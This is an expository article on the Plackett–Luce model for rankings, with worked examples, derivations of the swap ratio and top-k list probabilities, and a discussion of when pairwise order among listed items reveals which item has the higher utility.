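# Inferring which item has the higher utility from top-k rankings under the Plackett–Luce model

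## How the Plackett–Luce model turns utilities into rankings

The Plackett–Luce model is a probability model for rankings. Each item has a fixed number, called its utility, and a person builds a ranking from the top down by picking one item from the full set, then another from those that remain, and so on. Items with higher utility tend to be picked earlier, but each pick is partly random, so the same utilities can produce different rankings. Statisticians have applied the model to elections, horse races, consumer studies and hiring decisions.

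Researchers can't observe the utilities, so they try to infer from rankings which item has the higher one. If A ranks above B in most of the rankings, sometimes A does have the higher utility, and sometimes the answer depends on how the researcher counts the rankings. Knowing exactly which rankings a given set of utilities produces, and how often, helps explain why.

### Complete rankings and top-k lists

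In 2018, psychologists asked people to name, in order, the three US states that contributed most to the country's history. *When the Universe is Too Big* (Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers with an extended Plackett–Luce model. One person might write Virginia, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania. That answer is a *top-k list* with k = 3, meaning that it names the first k items in order and leaves the rest unordered. The three states on it are *listed* and the other forty-seven are *unlisted*. A *complete ranking* would put all fifty in order.

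A top-k list also gives information about the items left off it. If a person lists three of the fifty states and leaves out Ohio, we can infer that Ohio ranks below all three, and only the order among the forty-seven unlisted states is unknown. This assumes that the person considered Ohio, which is doubtful with fifty states. Hiring data often have the same form. The manual for *cmrologit*, a command in the statistics program Stata, uses a study in which Inge de Wolf asked 22 human resource managers to pick the 6 most suitable of 20 fictitious applicants and rank those 6. The managers expressed no preference among the other 14, but all 14 rank below the 6 they picked.

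A top-k list is different from a complete ranking of a smaller set, though the two are easy to confuse. Each pick in a top-k list beats every item not yet picked, whereas each item in a subset ranking beats only the remaining members of the subset. In the history survey, participants also rated ten states that the psychologists had drawn at random. Sorting the ratings gives an order of those ten, but no information about the other forty, which participants were not asked to rate. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) keeps the two kinds of data apart for this reason, and much of the software it reviews accepts only one of them.

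Item $i$ has a utility $u_i$, which can be any real number, and a *weight* $w_i = e^{u_i}$, which is always positive. The running example has four items, A, B, C and D, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their utilities are the natural logarithms of these weights, 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0. The basic model assumes that everyone who makes a ranking shares one set of utilities, and that people differ only by chance. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) is one of many attempts to relax this strong assumption, and it does so by sorting people into groups with different weights.

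### Luce's choice axiom

In the model, the chance that a person picks an item next is proportional to the item's weight. The usual justification is an axiom about single choices that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under *Luce's choice axiom*, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. If someone chooses coffee over tea at odds of 2 to 1 when those are the only options, the odds remain 2 to 1 when milk and juice are added to the menu.

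To put this in symbols, let $T$ be the set of all items, $S$ a subset of it, and $p_S(i)$ the probability that a person who must choose one item from $S$ chooses $i$. The axiom is

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts how Luce motivated his choice axiom. In his argument, a person chooses from the whole set $T$ in two stages, first settling on a subset $S$ and then choosing an item within it. The probability of choosing $i$ is the product of the probabilities of the two stages, $p_S(i) \times \sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)$. Luce argued that for a simple decision this product should not depend on the choice of $S$. The product equals $p_T(i)$ when $S = T$, so it must equal $p_T(i)$ for every subset $S$ that contains $i$. Dividing by the sum gives the axiom.

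The weights then come almost for free. Pick any positive constant $c$ and define $w_i = c \, p_T(i)$. Substituting into the axiom, the constant cancels and

$$p_S(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}$$

for every subset $S$. The converse holds too: any set of positive weights gives choice probabilities that obey the axiom. In the example, a person choosing one item from all four picks A with probability 4/8 and C with probability 1/8. From A and C alone the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. The odds are 4 to 1 both times.

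One testable consequence of the axiom is that odds multiply along a chain, which Yellott (1977) derives from the weights in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1, so an experimenter who has measured the first two probabilities (2/3 each) can predict the third (4/5). People do not always choose this way, most famously when two of the items are nearly identical. Luce seems to have expected such failures. According to an obituary in Decision Science News, he never put the axiom forward as the correct theory of choice, and he deliberately left out factors such as the similarity of items so that a failed prediction would show what the theory lacked.

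### Building a ranking pick by pick

The axiom covers only single choices, so getting to rankings takes a second assumption, which Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen call Luce's Ranking Postulate in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*. The postulate's standard form is that a person ranks items by making a series of independent choices. The person makes each choice from the items that remain, with the same probabilities as if those were the only items on offer. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, characterise the whole model by the axiom for single choices and independent choices in sequence.

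Write a list as $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$, with $r_1$ the item in first place. Let $D_s$ be the *remaining weight*, the total weight of the items still available just before the $s$-th pick. Then $D_1$ is the weight of all the items together, $D_2 = D_1 - w_{r_1}$, and so on. The probability of the list is the product of the probabilities of its picks:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_k) = \frac{w_{r_1}}{D_1} \times \frac{w_{r_2}}{D_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{w_{r_k}}{D_k}.$$

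For a complete ranking of $n$ items, $k = n$ and the last factor is always 1, since only one item is left. For a top-k list, the person stops after $k$ picks, so the product has $k$ factors. Unlisted items never appear in a numerator, but their weights are in every denominator, which is how the formula accounts for the listed items being chosen over them.

The four weights in the example add up to 8. A is first with probability 4/8, which leaves a weight of 4, and then B is second with probability 2/4. The top-2 list "A, B" therefore has probability 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4. For "B, A", B is first with probability 2/8, which leaves a weight of 6, and then A is second with probability 4/6. The product is 2/8 × 4/6 = 1/6. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other ten lists.

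| First | Second | First pick | Second pick | Probability of the list | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4/8 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| A | C | 4/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| A | D | 4/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| B | A | 2/8 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| B | C | 2/8 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 0.042 |
| B | D | 2/8 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 0.042 |
| C | A | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1/14 | 0.071 |
| C | B | 1/8 | 2/7 | 1/28 | 0.036 |
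| C | D | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/56 | 0.018 |
| D | A | 1/8 | 4/7 | 1/14 | 0.071 |
| D | B | 1/8 | 2/7 | 1/28 | 0.036 |
| D | C | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/56 | 0.018 |

The lists "A, B" and "B, A" contain the same two items, and their probabilities differ only because the total weight remaining for the second pick depends on which item was picked first.

Adding up the rows that include an item gives the chance that it makes the list, which is 17/21 (0.81) for A, 4/7 (0.57) for B, and 13/42 (0.31) for C and for D. The probabilities for each single pick are proportional to the weights, but the chances of appearing in a longer list are not. A has four times the weight of C but appears only about 2.6 times as often. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, warn against assuming proportionality and give the extreme case of a complete ranking, where every item is certain to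 appear whatever its weight.

The statistician R. L. Plackett arrived at the formula differently, by studying probability distributions over all the possible orders of a set of objects. *The Analysis of Permutations* (Plackett, 1975) defines a family of these distributions with up to $r! - 1$ parameters for $r$ objects and applies it to voting data. Four objects have 24 orders, so 23 parameters are enough to describe any distribution over them. The Plackett–Luce model uses only one weight per item. Henery (2008) calls it Plackett's "first-order model" in *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races*.

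Economists mostly call the same model the *rank-ordered logit*, and marketing researchers call it the *exploded logit*. "Logit" is the economists' word for a choice model with probabilities proportional to exponentials of utility. "Exploded" fits because a ranking can be split into separate choices. Turner and colleagues explain that the ranking "3, 1, 2" of three items is equivalent to two separate observations: a choice of item 3 from all three, and a choice of item 1 from items 1 and 2.

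### Noisy utilities and a race

So far, we have described a ranking as a sequence of choices. Two other descriptions give exactly the same probabilities without such a sequence, and each makes some facts about the model much easier to see.

In the first, each item gets a score, its utility plus a random term, and the items line up from the highest score to the lowest. Any model of this form is a *random utility model*. The idea is older than Luce's axiom and goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 gave the random terms a normal distribution. To get Plackett–Luce rankings the random terms must instead be independent draws from the *Gumbel distribution*, for which

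$$P(G \le x) = e^{-e^{-x}}.$$

The standard Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail and a standard deviation of about 1.28. Item $i$ has the score $X_i = u_i + G_i$, where $G_i$ is a draw from this distribution. The claim is that sorting the scores from highest to lowest produces each ranking with the probability given by the product formula above.

The quickest proof goes through the other description, which is a race. Turn each score into an arrival time by setting $T_i = e^{-X_i}$. A higher score means an earlier arrival, so the order of arrival is the order of the ranking. The probability that item $i$ has still not arrived at time $t$ is

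$$P(T_i > t) = P(X_i < -\ln t) = e^{-e^{u_i + \ln t}} = e^{-w_i t},$$

and a waiting time with this property is, by definition, an exponential time with rate $w_i$. Heavier items have higher rates and shorter average waits: $1/4$ for A, $1/2$ for B, and 1 for C and D.

Now find the chance that $i$ arrives first among a set of items with total weight $W$. Item $i$ must arrive at some time $t$, and every other item must still be on its way at that time. Multiplying the probabilities and adding over all possible $t$ gives

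$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-w_j t} \, dt = w_i \int_0^\infty e^{-W t} \, dt = \frac{w_i}{W},$$

which is the first factor of the product formula. For the second factor, use the fact that exponential times have no memory: if an item has not arrived by time $t$, its further wait after $t$ has the same distribution as its wait had at the start. When the winner comes in, the remaining items in effect begin a fresh race with their old rates, and the next one home is item $j$ with probability $w_j / D_2$. Repeat until everyone has arrived and the full formula appears. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, fits this whole argument into two sentences. Stopping the clock after $k$ arrivals gives a top-k list, and Kool and colleagues state that case as a theorem about the $k$ largest Gumbel scores.

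To simulate a ranking, a computer takes a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 for each item and computes its Gumbel term, $-\ln(-\ln U)$. Suppose the random numbers for A, B, C and D are 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20. The Gumbel terms are then −0.19, 2.25, 0.37 and −0.48, and adding the utilities gives scores of 1.20, 2.94, 0.37 and −0.48. The ranking is B, A, C, D. B ranks above A despite its lower utility because its Gumbel term is much larger. In the race version, B arrives at time 0.05, A at 0.30, C at 0.69 and D at 1.61.

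The race also simplifies calculations that are clumsy to do pick by pick, such as the probability that A and B take the top two places in either order. This happens when both arrive before C and D. The first arrival among C and D has the combined rate 1 + 1 = 2, so it comes before A with probability 2/6, before B with probability 2/4, and before both with probability 2/8. A and B therefore both arrive before it with probability 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/12, which matches the sum of 1/4 and 1/6 from the table. *Mult-DPO* uses the same inclusion–exclusion method for larger sets.

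The Gumbel distribution is used partly for computational convenience, as the Stata manual notes, but it also has a theoretical justification. In the 1960s, Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that Gumbel noise yields Luce's axiom, though nobody then knew whether other noise distributions would too. Yellott showed in 1977 that only the Gumbel does when people choose among three items as well as between two, provided that the random terms are independent and share one distribution. If people only ever choose between two items, some other distributions give the same choice probabilities.

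Yellott also reached the same conclusion from a weaker premise. Suppose a person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If they were instead offered ten identical copies of each, the probability that they choose coffee should presumably stay the same. Among random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies. Thurstone's normal noise does not, although its predictions for pairs are so close to Luce's that the two are hard to distinguish experimentally.

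### The order within a subset, and of two items

If we choose a subset of the items before the race starts, say B, C and D, their order among themselves is the order of a race with only those three in it. This is because the arrival times are independent, so A's presence has no effect on when the others arrive. Within any subset fixed in advance, the order therefore follows a Plackett–Luce model with the same weights, which is called the *subset property*. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states the property in terms of weights, and El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model*, write it as a sum over every complete ranking that agrees with the given order of the subset. That sum can have an enormous number of terms, but it always simplifies to the short Plackett–Luce product for the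 subset.

Someone could rank all fifty states and report only the order of the ten a researcher asked for, or rank only those ten. Under the Plackett–Luce model, both procedures give the same distribution of answers. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, call this context independence and point out that their own, more flexible models generally lack it, so users of those models, unlike users of Plackett–Luce, need to know which procedure produced the data.

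The smallest interesting subset has two members. Over complete rankings, the probability that $i$ stands above $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

The probability that A ranks above B is 4/6, or 2/3. Adding the probabilities of all rankings with A above B gives the same result. Rankings that start with A have probability 1/2, and those that start with "C, A" or "D, A" have a combined probability of 1/7. C and D take the first two places with probability 1/28, and A then comes third with probability 2/3, which contributes 1/42. The total is 1/2 + 1/7 + 1/42 = 2/3.

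The formula is the *Bradley–Terry model* for paired comparisons. Ernst Zermelo formulated it for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues note that chess still uses a close relative, Elo ratings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives the model as a race between two exponential times, as above.

Since the probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities, a few values give a feel for the scale.

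| Utility gap | Ratio of weights | Higher-utility item is above | Lower-utility item is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

If two items' utilities differ by 0.1, a single ranking is barely better than a coin toss at showing which is higher. At a gap of 1, the lower-utility item still ranks ahead more than a quarter of the time, because the random terms have a standard deviation of 1.28, which is larger than the gap. At a gap of 2, it ranks ahead about one time in eight.

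The pair formula applies only when the pair is fixed in advance and the ranking orders both items. The ranking itself determines which items appear in a top-k list, so if two items are both on the list, the probability that one ranks above the other generally differs from the formula's value.

The derivation also assumes that people pick the best item first. A person who picks the worst item first produces a different distribution over rankings. This can be modelled by giving each item the weight $1/w$, so that heavy items are unlikely to be picked early. Every pair then has the same probabilities as before, but full rankings have different ones. With only A, B and C, the order B, A, C has probability 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.229 when the person works from the top, and 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.190 from the bottom. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized thurstone models for ranking*, traces the difference to the lopsided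 shape of the Gumbel distribution, and adds that for three items it never exceeds 0.05, which is too small for most experiments to detect. By a theorem of Block and Marschak, Luce-style picking from the top and from the bottom can agree on all rankings only if the person is indifferent between all the items.

### Why only differences in utility can be learned

Adding the same number $c$ to every utility leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged. Every weight is multiplied by $e^c$, and so is every remaining weight $D_s$, since it is a sum of weights, so the factor cancels in the probability of each pick. For example, utilities of 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0 give every top-2 list the same probability as utilities of 101.386, 100.693, 100 and 100, so we could not distinguish the two sets from any number of rankings.

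Analysts resolve this by convention. Han and Xu require the utilities to sum to zero, which gives 0.866, 0.173, −0.520 and −0.520 in the example. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues at one point scale the best item's weight to 1, which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The gap in utility between A and B is 0.693 under either convention, and only such gaps can be estimated from the data.

A utility therefore has no zero point, so its sign does not show whether people like or dislike the item. A set of four excellent restaurants and a set of four terrible ones could have identical utilities. Utilities from two surveys that share no items are not comparable either, because a different constant can be added to each survey's utilities. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from human preferences, states that its own estimated utilities are likewise known only up to a shift, and that comparisons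 are meaningful only between items that the data connect.

The unit of utility is also a convention. Doubling every utility and every random term doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged, so rankings alone can't distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with proportionally less noise. The model fixes the Gumbel distribution at its standard spread, which means that utility is measured relative to the noise. If two items are one unit apart, people rank the better one above the other 73 percent of the time.

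## Why swapping two items changes a ranking's probability

In the running example, A has higher utility than B, and the top-2 list "A, B" is more probable than "B, A" (1/4 against 1/6). Likewise, for any two items in a Plackett–Luce ranking, the ranking is more probable with the higher-utility item ahead than with the two swapped, however far apart they are and whatever the order of the other items.

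### The swap ratio

We swap item $i$ in position $a$ of a list with item $j$ in a later position $b$, leaving every other item in place. Each pick contributes a fraction, the picked item's weight over the remaining weight $D_s$, so we can look at the numerators and denominators separately.

The swap does not change the product of the numerators because it only reorders the factors, moving $w_i$ from pick $a$ to pick $b$ and $w_j$ from pick $b$ to pick $a$.

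Most of the denominators stay the same too. Up to and including pick $a$, the same items have gone in both versions. After pick $b$, both $i$ and $j$ have gone in both versions. Only picks $a+1$ to $b$ differ: in the original list $i$ has gone and $j$ is still available, and in the swapped list it is the other way round. The remaining weight at each of these picks therefore changes from $D_s$ to $D_s + w_i - w_j$. Dividing the original probability by the swapped one gives

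$$\frac{P(\text{original})}{P(\text{swapped})} = \prod_{s=a+1}^{b} \frac{D_s + w_i - w_j}{D_s},$$

with every $D_s$ taken from the original list. If $w_i > w_j$, each factor is above 1, and so is the product. If $w_i < w_j$, each factor is below 1. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 exactly when $i$ has the higher utility. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues use the same argument about denominators, though they need only the direction of the inequality and not its size.

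A heavy item makes every other pick less likely while it remains available. If a person picks the heavier item, A, early, the later picks don't compete with it. If they pick B early instead, A stays in the pool, and each item they pick before A has to compete with it.

The ratio of the probability of "A, B" to that of "B, A" depends only on the second pick. After A is picked, the remaining weight is 4, so the ratio is (4 + 4 − 2)/4 = 1.5, which agrees with 1/4 divided by 1/6. The table shows the ratio for complete rankings with A and B in every pair of positions, keeping C ahead of D.

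| Original | Swapped | Factors | Ratio | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | 6/4 | 1.50 | 1/8 and 1/12 |
| C, A, B, D | C, B, A, D | 5/3 | 1.67 | 1/21 and 1/35 |
| C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A | 4/2 | 2.00 | 1/84 and 1/168 |
| A, C, B, D | B, C, A, D | 6/4 × 5/3 | 2.50 | 1/12 and 1/30 |
| C, A, D, B | C, B, D, A | 5/3 × 4/2 | 3.33 | 1/42 and 1/140 |
| A, C, D, B | B, C, D, A | 6/4 × 5/3 × 4/2 | 5.00 | 1/24 and 1/120 |

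### Why the positions matter

In the top three rows, the swapped items are always neighbours, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2 as the pair moves down the ranking. Each factor equals $1 + (w_i - w_j)/D_s$. The difference in weight is always 2, but the remaining weight falls with every pick, so the same difference becomes a larger share of it. When A and B are the last two items left, the ratio is $w_i/w_j = 2$.

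The further apart the two swapped items are, the more picks have different denominators in the two rankings. In "A, C, D, B" and "B, C, D, A", the denominators differ at the last three picks. A is missing from the pool at all three in the original ranking and present at all three in the swapped one, which is why one ranking is five times as probable as the other.

When $i$ has the higher utility, no factor can exceed $w_i/w_j$, because $D_s$ always includes $w_j$. The whole ratio therefore lies between 1 and $(w_i/w_j)^{b-a}$. For A and B, which are three places apart, the upper limit is 8 and the actual ratio is 5.

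With many items, a swap near the top can make little difference to a ranking's probability. Suppose one of the fifty US states has a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 1. The remaining weight at the second pick is 49 if the heavy state was picked first and 50 if it was not, so swapping the heavy state from first to second place gives a probability ratio of only 50/49, or about 1.02. Swapping it from first to third gives 50/49 × 49/48, or about 1.04. If the heavy state is instead in one of the last two places of a complete ranking, swapping those two gives a ratio of 2. The order within a top-3 list of states is therefore weak evidence about their utilities, even when one state has twice the weight of another.

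### Replacing a listed item with an unlisted one

If a top-k list names $i$ but not $j$, we can't swap their positions on the list, but we can take $i$ off and put $j$ in its place. Now the numerators change as well. Say $i$ is in position $h$. The numerator of that pick changes from $w_i$ to $w_j$, and nothing later on the list compensates, because $j$ had no numerator of its own to give up. The denominators change as before, except that they differ all the way to the end of the list:

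$$\frac{P(\text{list with } i)}{P(\text{list with } j)} = \frac{w_i}{w_j} \times \prod_{s=h+1}^{k} \frac{D_s + w_i - w_j}{D_s}.$$

For "A, C" against "B, C", the weights contribute a factor of 4/2 and the second pick contributes a factor of 6/4, so the ratio is 3. The probabilities in the earlier table, 1/8 and 1/24, give the same ratio. For "C, A" against "C, B", no picks follow the replaced item, so only the weights matter and the ratio is 2. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality as a step towards their bounds on how often people consider each item.

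When $i$ has the higher utility, this ratio is at least $w_i/w_j$, no matter how many items there are. In the example with fifty states, swapping the heavy state from first place to second changed the probability by 2 percent, while replacing it with an unlisted state at least halves the probability. Utility can therefore affect which items make a short list much more strongly than it affects their order.

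### The most probable ranking

The most probable complete ranking sorts the items from highest utility to lowest. In any ranking that is not sorted this way, some item stands directly above a neighbour with a higher utility. Swapping those two raises the probability, so an unsorted ranking cannot be the most probable. Because there are only finitely many rankings, one of them must have the highest probability, and that ranking must be sorted. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues state this result without proof.

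The argument also gives a route from any ranking to a sorted one, with the probability rising at every step. Starting from "C, D, B, A":

| Ranking | Probability | Next swap |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, B, A | 1/168 | A moves above B |
| C, D, A, B | 1/84 | A moves above D |
| C, A, D, B | 1/42 | A moves above C |
| A, C, D, B | 1/24 | B moves above D |
| A, C, B, D | 1/12 | B moves above C |
| A, B, C, D | 1/8 | none |

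C and D have equal utilities, so "A, B, D, C" also has probability 1/8. By the same reasoning, the least probable rankings list the items from lowest utility to highest.

For top-k lists, we need to consider replacing items as well as swapping them. If a list omits an item with a higher utility than one it contains, replacing the lower-utility item with the omitted one raises the list's probability. If the listed items are not in decreasing order of utility, swapping two that are out of order also raises it. The most probable list therefore contains the $k$ items with the highest utilities, in decreasing order, as "A, B" does in the example.

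Collecting many rankings and picking the most frequent one could work for ordering four items, although even then the two most probable rankings together account for only a quarter of all rankings. But fifty states have 117,600 possible top-3 lists, so in a survey of a few thousand people most lists will not occur at all, and the most frequent one may be ahead only by chance.

### How often an item reaches the first $l$ positions

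The share of rankings that place an item in the first $l$ positions is a more practical quantity. If everyone considers all the items, then of two items, the one with the higher utility has the higher share for any $l$ less than the total number of items.

Let $i$ have a higher utility than $j$. Rankings with both items in the first $l$ positions add equally to both shares, and rankings with neither add nothing, so any difference comes from rankings with exactly one of the two. We can pair each list of $l$ items that contains $i$ but not $j$ with the list that has $j$ in $i$'s place. Every list that contains $j$ but not $i$ appears in exactly one pair. In each pair, the list with $i$ is more probable by a factor of at least $w_i/w_j$, so summing over the pairs gives $i$ the higher share.

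In the example with $l = 2$, A appears without B with probability 33/84, and B appears without A with probability 13/84. The ratio is about 2.5, above the guaranteed minimum of 2. They appear together with probability 35/84, and adding this to each gives the probabilities found earlier, 68/84 = 17/21 for A and 48/84 = 4/7 for B.

| Item | First | In the first two | In the first three | In all four |
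|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.810 | 0.957 | 1 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.845 | 1 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.310 | 0.599 | 1 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.310 | 0.599 | 1 |

The order of the items is the same in every column but the last, but the ratios between unequal shares move closer to 1 as $l$ grows. A comes first twice as often as B, but is among the first three only 1.13 times as often. The same pattern appears in *successive sampling*, where survey statisticians draw units one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to size, so the order of the draws follows the Plackett–Luce formula. Kochar and Korwar (2001), in *On random sampling without replacement from a finite population*, show that the inclusion probabilities, divided by the sample size, are never more unequal than the probabilities of a single draw. For two draws from the example, dividing the shares by 2 gives 0.405,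 0.286, 0.155 and 0.155, which are closer together than 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

Since the higher-utility item leads at every cut-off, it also has the better average position. The averages are 1.73 for A, 2.33 for B and 2.97 for both C and D. However, if people overlook some items, a lower-utility item can appear more often because more people think of it.

### Other models with the swap property

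We say a ranking model has the *swap property* if the items have an underlying order such that putting the better of two items in the earlier of their two positions never makes a ranking less probable. The Plackett–Luce model has this property, as do many others, and statisticians have given it several names. Hollander, Proschan and Sethuraman studied it in *Functions Decreasing in Transposition and Their Applications in Ranking Problems* (1977). Their functions take two lists of numbers, here the items' utilities and their places counted from the bottom. The value stays the same if we relabel the items the same way in both lists, and it never rises if we swap two entries in one list that were in the same order as the corresponding entries in the other. Kochar and Korwar use the later term "arrangement increasing", and prove the property for ordered successive samples, which are top-k Plackett–Luce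 lists. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, calls it "complete consensus".

#### Log-concave noise

A random utility model has the swap property if the noise for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution has a *log-concave* density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. Marden credits this result to Henery (1981) and states log-concavity in an equivalent form, a monotone likelihood ratio.

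To see why the shape of the noise matters, suppose that $i$ has utility 1 and $j$ has utility 0, and that their scores turn out to be 3 and 2 in some order. If $i$ has the higher score, the two noise terms must be 2 and 2. If $j$ has it, they must be 3 for $j$ and 1 for $i$. The noise terms add up to 4 in both cases, but they are further apart in the second. With a log-concave density $g$, spreading two noise terms apart without changing their sum never makes them more likely, so $g(2)\,g(2) \ge g(3)\,g(1)$. In general, for scores $x > y$ and utilities $u_i > u_j$,

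$$g(x - u_i)\, g(y - u_j) \ge g(x - u_j)\, g(y - u_i).$$

The probability of a ranking is the total over all combinations of scores that produce it. Pairing each combination with the one in which $i$ and $j$ have exchanged scores turns the inequality for scores into an inequality for rankings. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017) proves this for Gumbel and normal noise. The standard Gumbel density is log-concave because $\ln g(x) = -x - e^{-x}$ has second derivative $-e^{-x}$, which is always negative. The logistic density is also log-concave.

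Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the property because they had to choose a voting rule, and voting rules often disagree about who wins. Their data were 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks people to choose between outcomes of unavoidable car accidents. They proved that with Gumbel or normal noise, the highest-utility option always wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never harms an option for moving up someone's ranking. The theorem applies to the model's exact ranking probabilities, so it does not rule out a different winner in a finite sample.

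Without log-concavity, the swap property can fail. Suppose the noise added to each utility is 0 or 3 with equal probability, and items K, L, M and N have utilities 3.5, 2, 1 and 0. There are 16 equally likely combinations of noise. The ranking "K, N, L, M" occurs in two of them, where N's noise is 3, L's and M's are 0, and K's is either value. Swapping M and N gives "K, M, L, N", which occurs in only one, where K's and M's noise is 3 and L's and N's is 0. The ranking with N in the better position is therefore twice as probable, even though M has the higher utility.

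Some of the consequences still hold. In this example, M ranks above N with probability 3/4. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) assumes log-concave noise throughout, but to determine which item in a pair is more likely to be preferred, it uses only the assumption that the noise terms are independent draws from one distribution.

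The order of the top-$l$ shares also holds without log-concavity, a result that Marden attributes to Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci. Suppose that $j$ reaches the first $l$ positions and $i$, which has the higher utility, does not. If they swap noise terms, $i$ gets a score above $j$'s old one and $j$ gets a score below $i$'s old one, so $i$ is in and $j$ is out. The swapped noise is exactly as likely as the original, so $i$ gets in without $j$ at least as often as $j$ gets in without $i$.

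#### Models without noisy scores

The swap property also holds in models that don't start from scores. In the Bradley–Terry–Mallows model, a person compares every pair of items separately, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and starts again if the answers don't form a consistent ranking. The probability of a ranking of $n$ items is proportional to the product of $w_{r_s}^{\,n-s}$ over its positions. Swapping $i$ and $j$ changes it by a factor of exactly $(w_i/w_j)^{b-a}$, the upper limit of the Plackett–Luce ratio. This factor depends on the items' positions only through the distance between them, so swapping two neighbours has the same effect at the top of the ranking as at the bottom.

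Marden also lists the Mallows φ model, in which a ranking's probability falls by a constant factor for each pair of items ordered differently from a central ranking, and several models that use other measures of distance from a central ranking. If the pairwise probabilities in the compare-and-restart procedure are arbitrary, the model may have only a weaker version of the property that covers neighbouring items. The weaker version is enough for the proof about the most probable ranking, because that proof swaps only neighbours.

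Mixing populations preserves the swap property if they agree on the order of the items' utilities. Suppose younger and older voters follow Plackett–Luce models with different weights but the same order of utilities. The combined rankings generally don't follow a single Plackett–Luce model. But within each group, swapping two items to put the one with higher utility first makes a ranking more probable, so the same is true in the combined population.

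The property can fail if the groups disagree about the order. In an example from Marden, with the items renamed, 55 percent of people rank X, Y, Z and 45 percent rank Z, Y, X. Most people rank X above Y, but Y is always in the first two positions and X is there only 55 percent of the time.

The swap property can fail even when pairwise majorities and top-$l$ shares agree on which item is better. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) gives an example with three equally common rankings, which in the same letters are "X, Y, Z", "X, Z, Y" and "Z, Y, X". Majorities prefer X to Z and Z to Y, and the shares give the same order, except that all three items appear equally often in the first two positions. X is better than Y by both measures, but "Z, Y, X" makes up a third of the rankings and "Z, X, Y" never occurs.

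## What pairwise order reveals about utility

Suppose a researcher has many top-k lists and wants to know which of two items, $i$ and $j$, has the higher utility. One simple method is to keep only the lists that name both items and count how often each is ahead of the other. We call this the *both-listed comparison*. Under the Plackett–Luce model, it points to the right item:

$$P(i \text{ above } j \mid \text{both listed}) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u_i > u_j.$$

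This holds for every $k \ge 2$ and for any number of other items with any utilities. It concerns the model's exact probabilities, however, and in a small collection of lists the item with the lower utility can be ahead by chance.

### Pairing each list with its twin

If a list contains both items with $i$ ahead, swapping them gives another list, its twin, with $j$ ahead. Swapping again restores the original, so the lists that contain both items form pairs of twins, one with $i$ ahead and the other with $j$ ahead.

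If $u_i > u_j$, the swap ratio is above 1, so in every pair the list with $i$ ahead is more probable. Summed over all pairs, the lists with $i$ ahead therefore have more than half of the total probability. If the utilities are equal, the two lists in each pair are equally probable and the share is exactly one half. If $u_i < u_j$, the share is below one half. Since these are the only three cases, a share above one half occurs only when $u_i > u_j$.

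In the running example, with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, twelve top-3 lists name both A and B. They form six pairs, and the table gives the three that include C. The other three have D in place of C and the same probabilities.

| A ahead | Probability | B ahead | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/8 | B, A, C | 1/12 |
| A, C, B | 1/12 | B, C, A | 1/30 |
| C, A, B | 1/21 | C, B, A | 1/35 |

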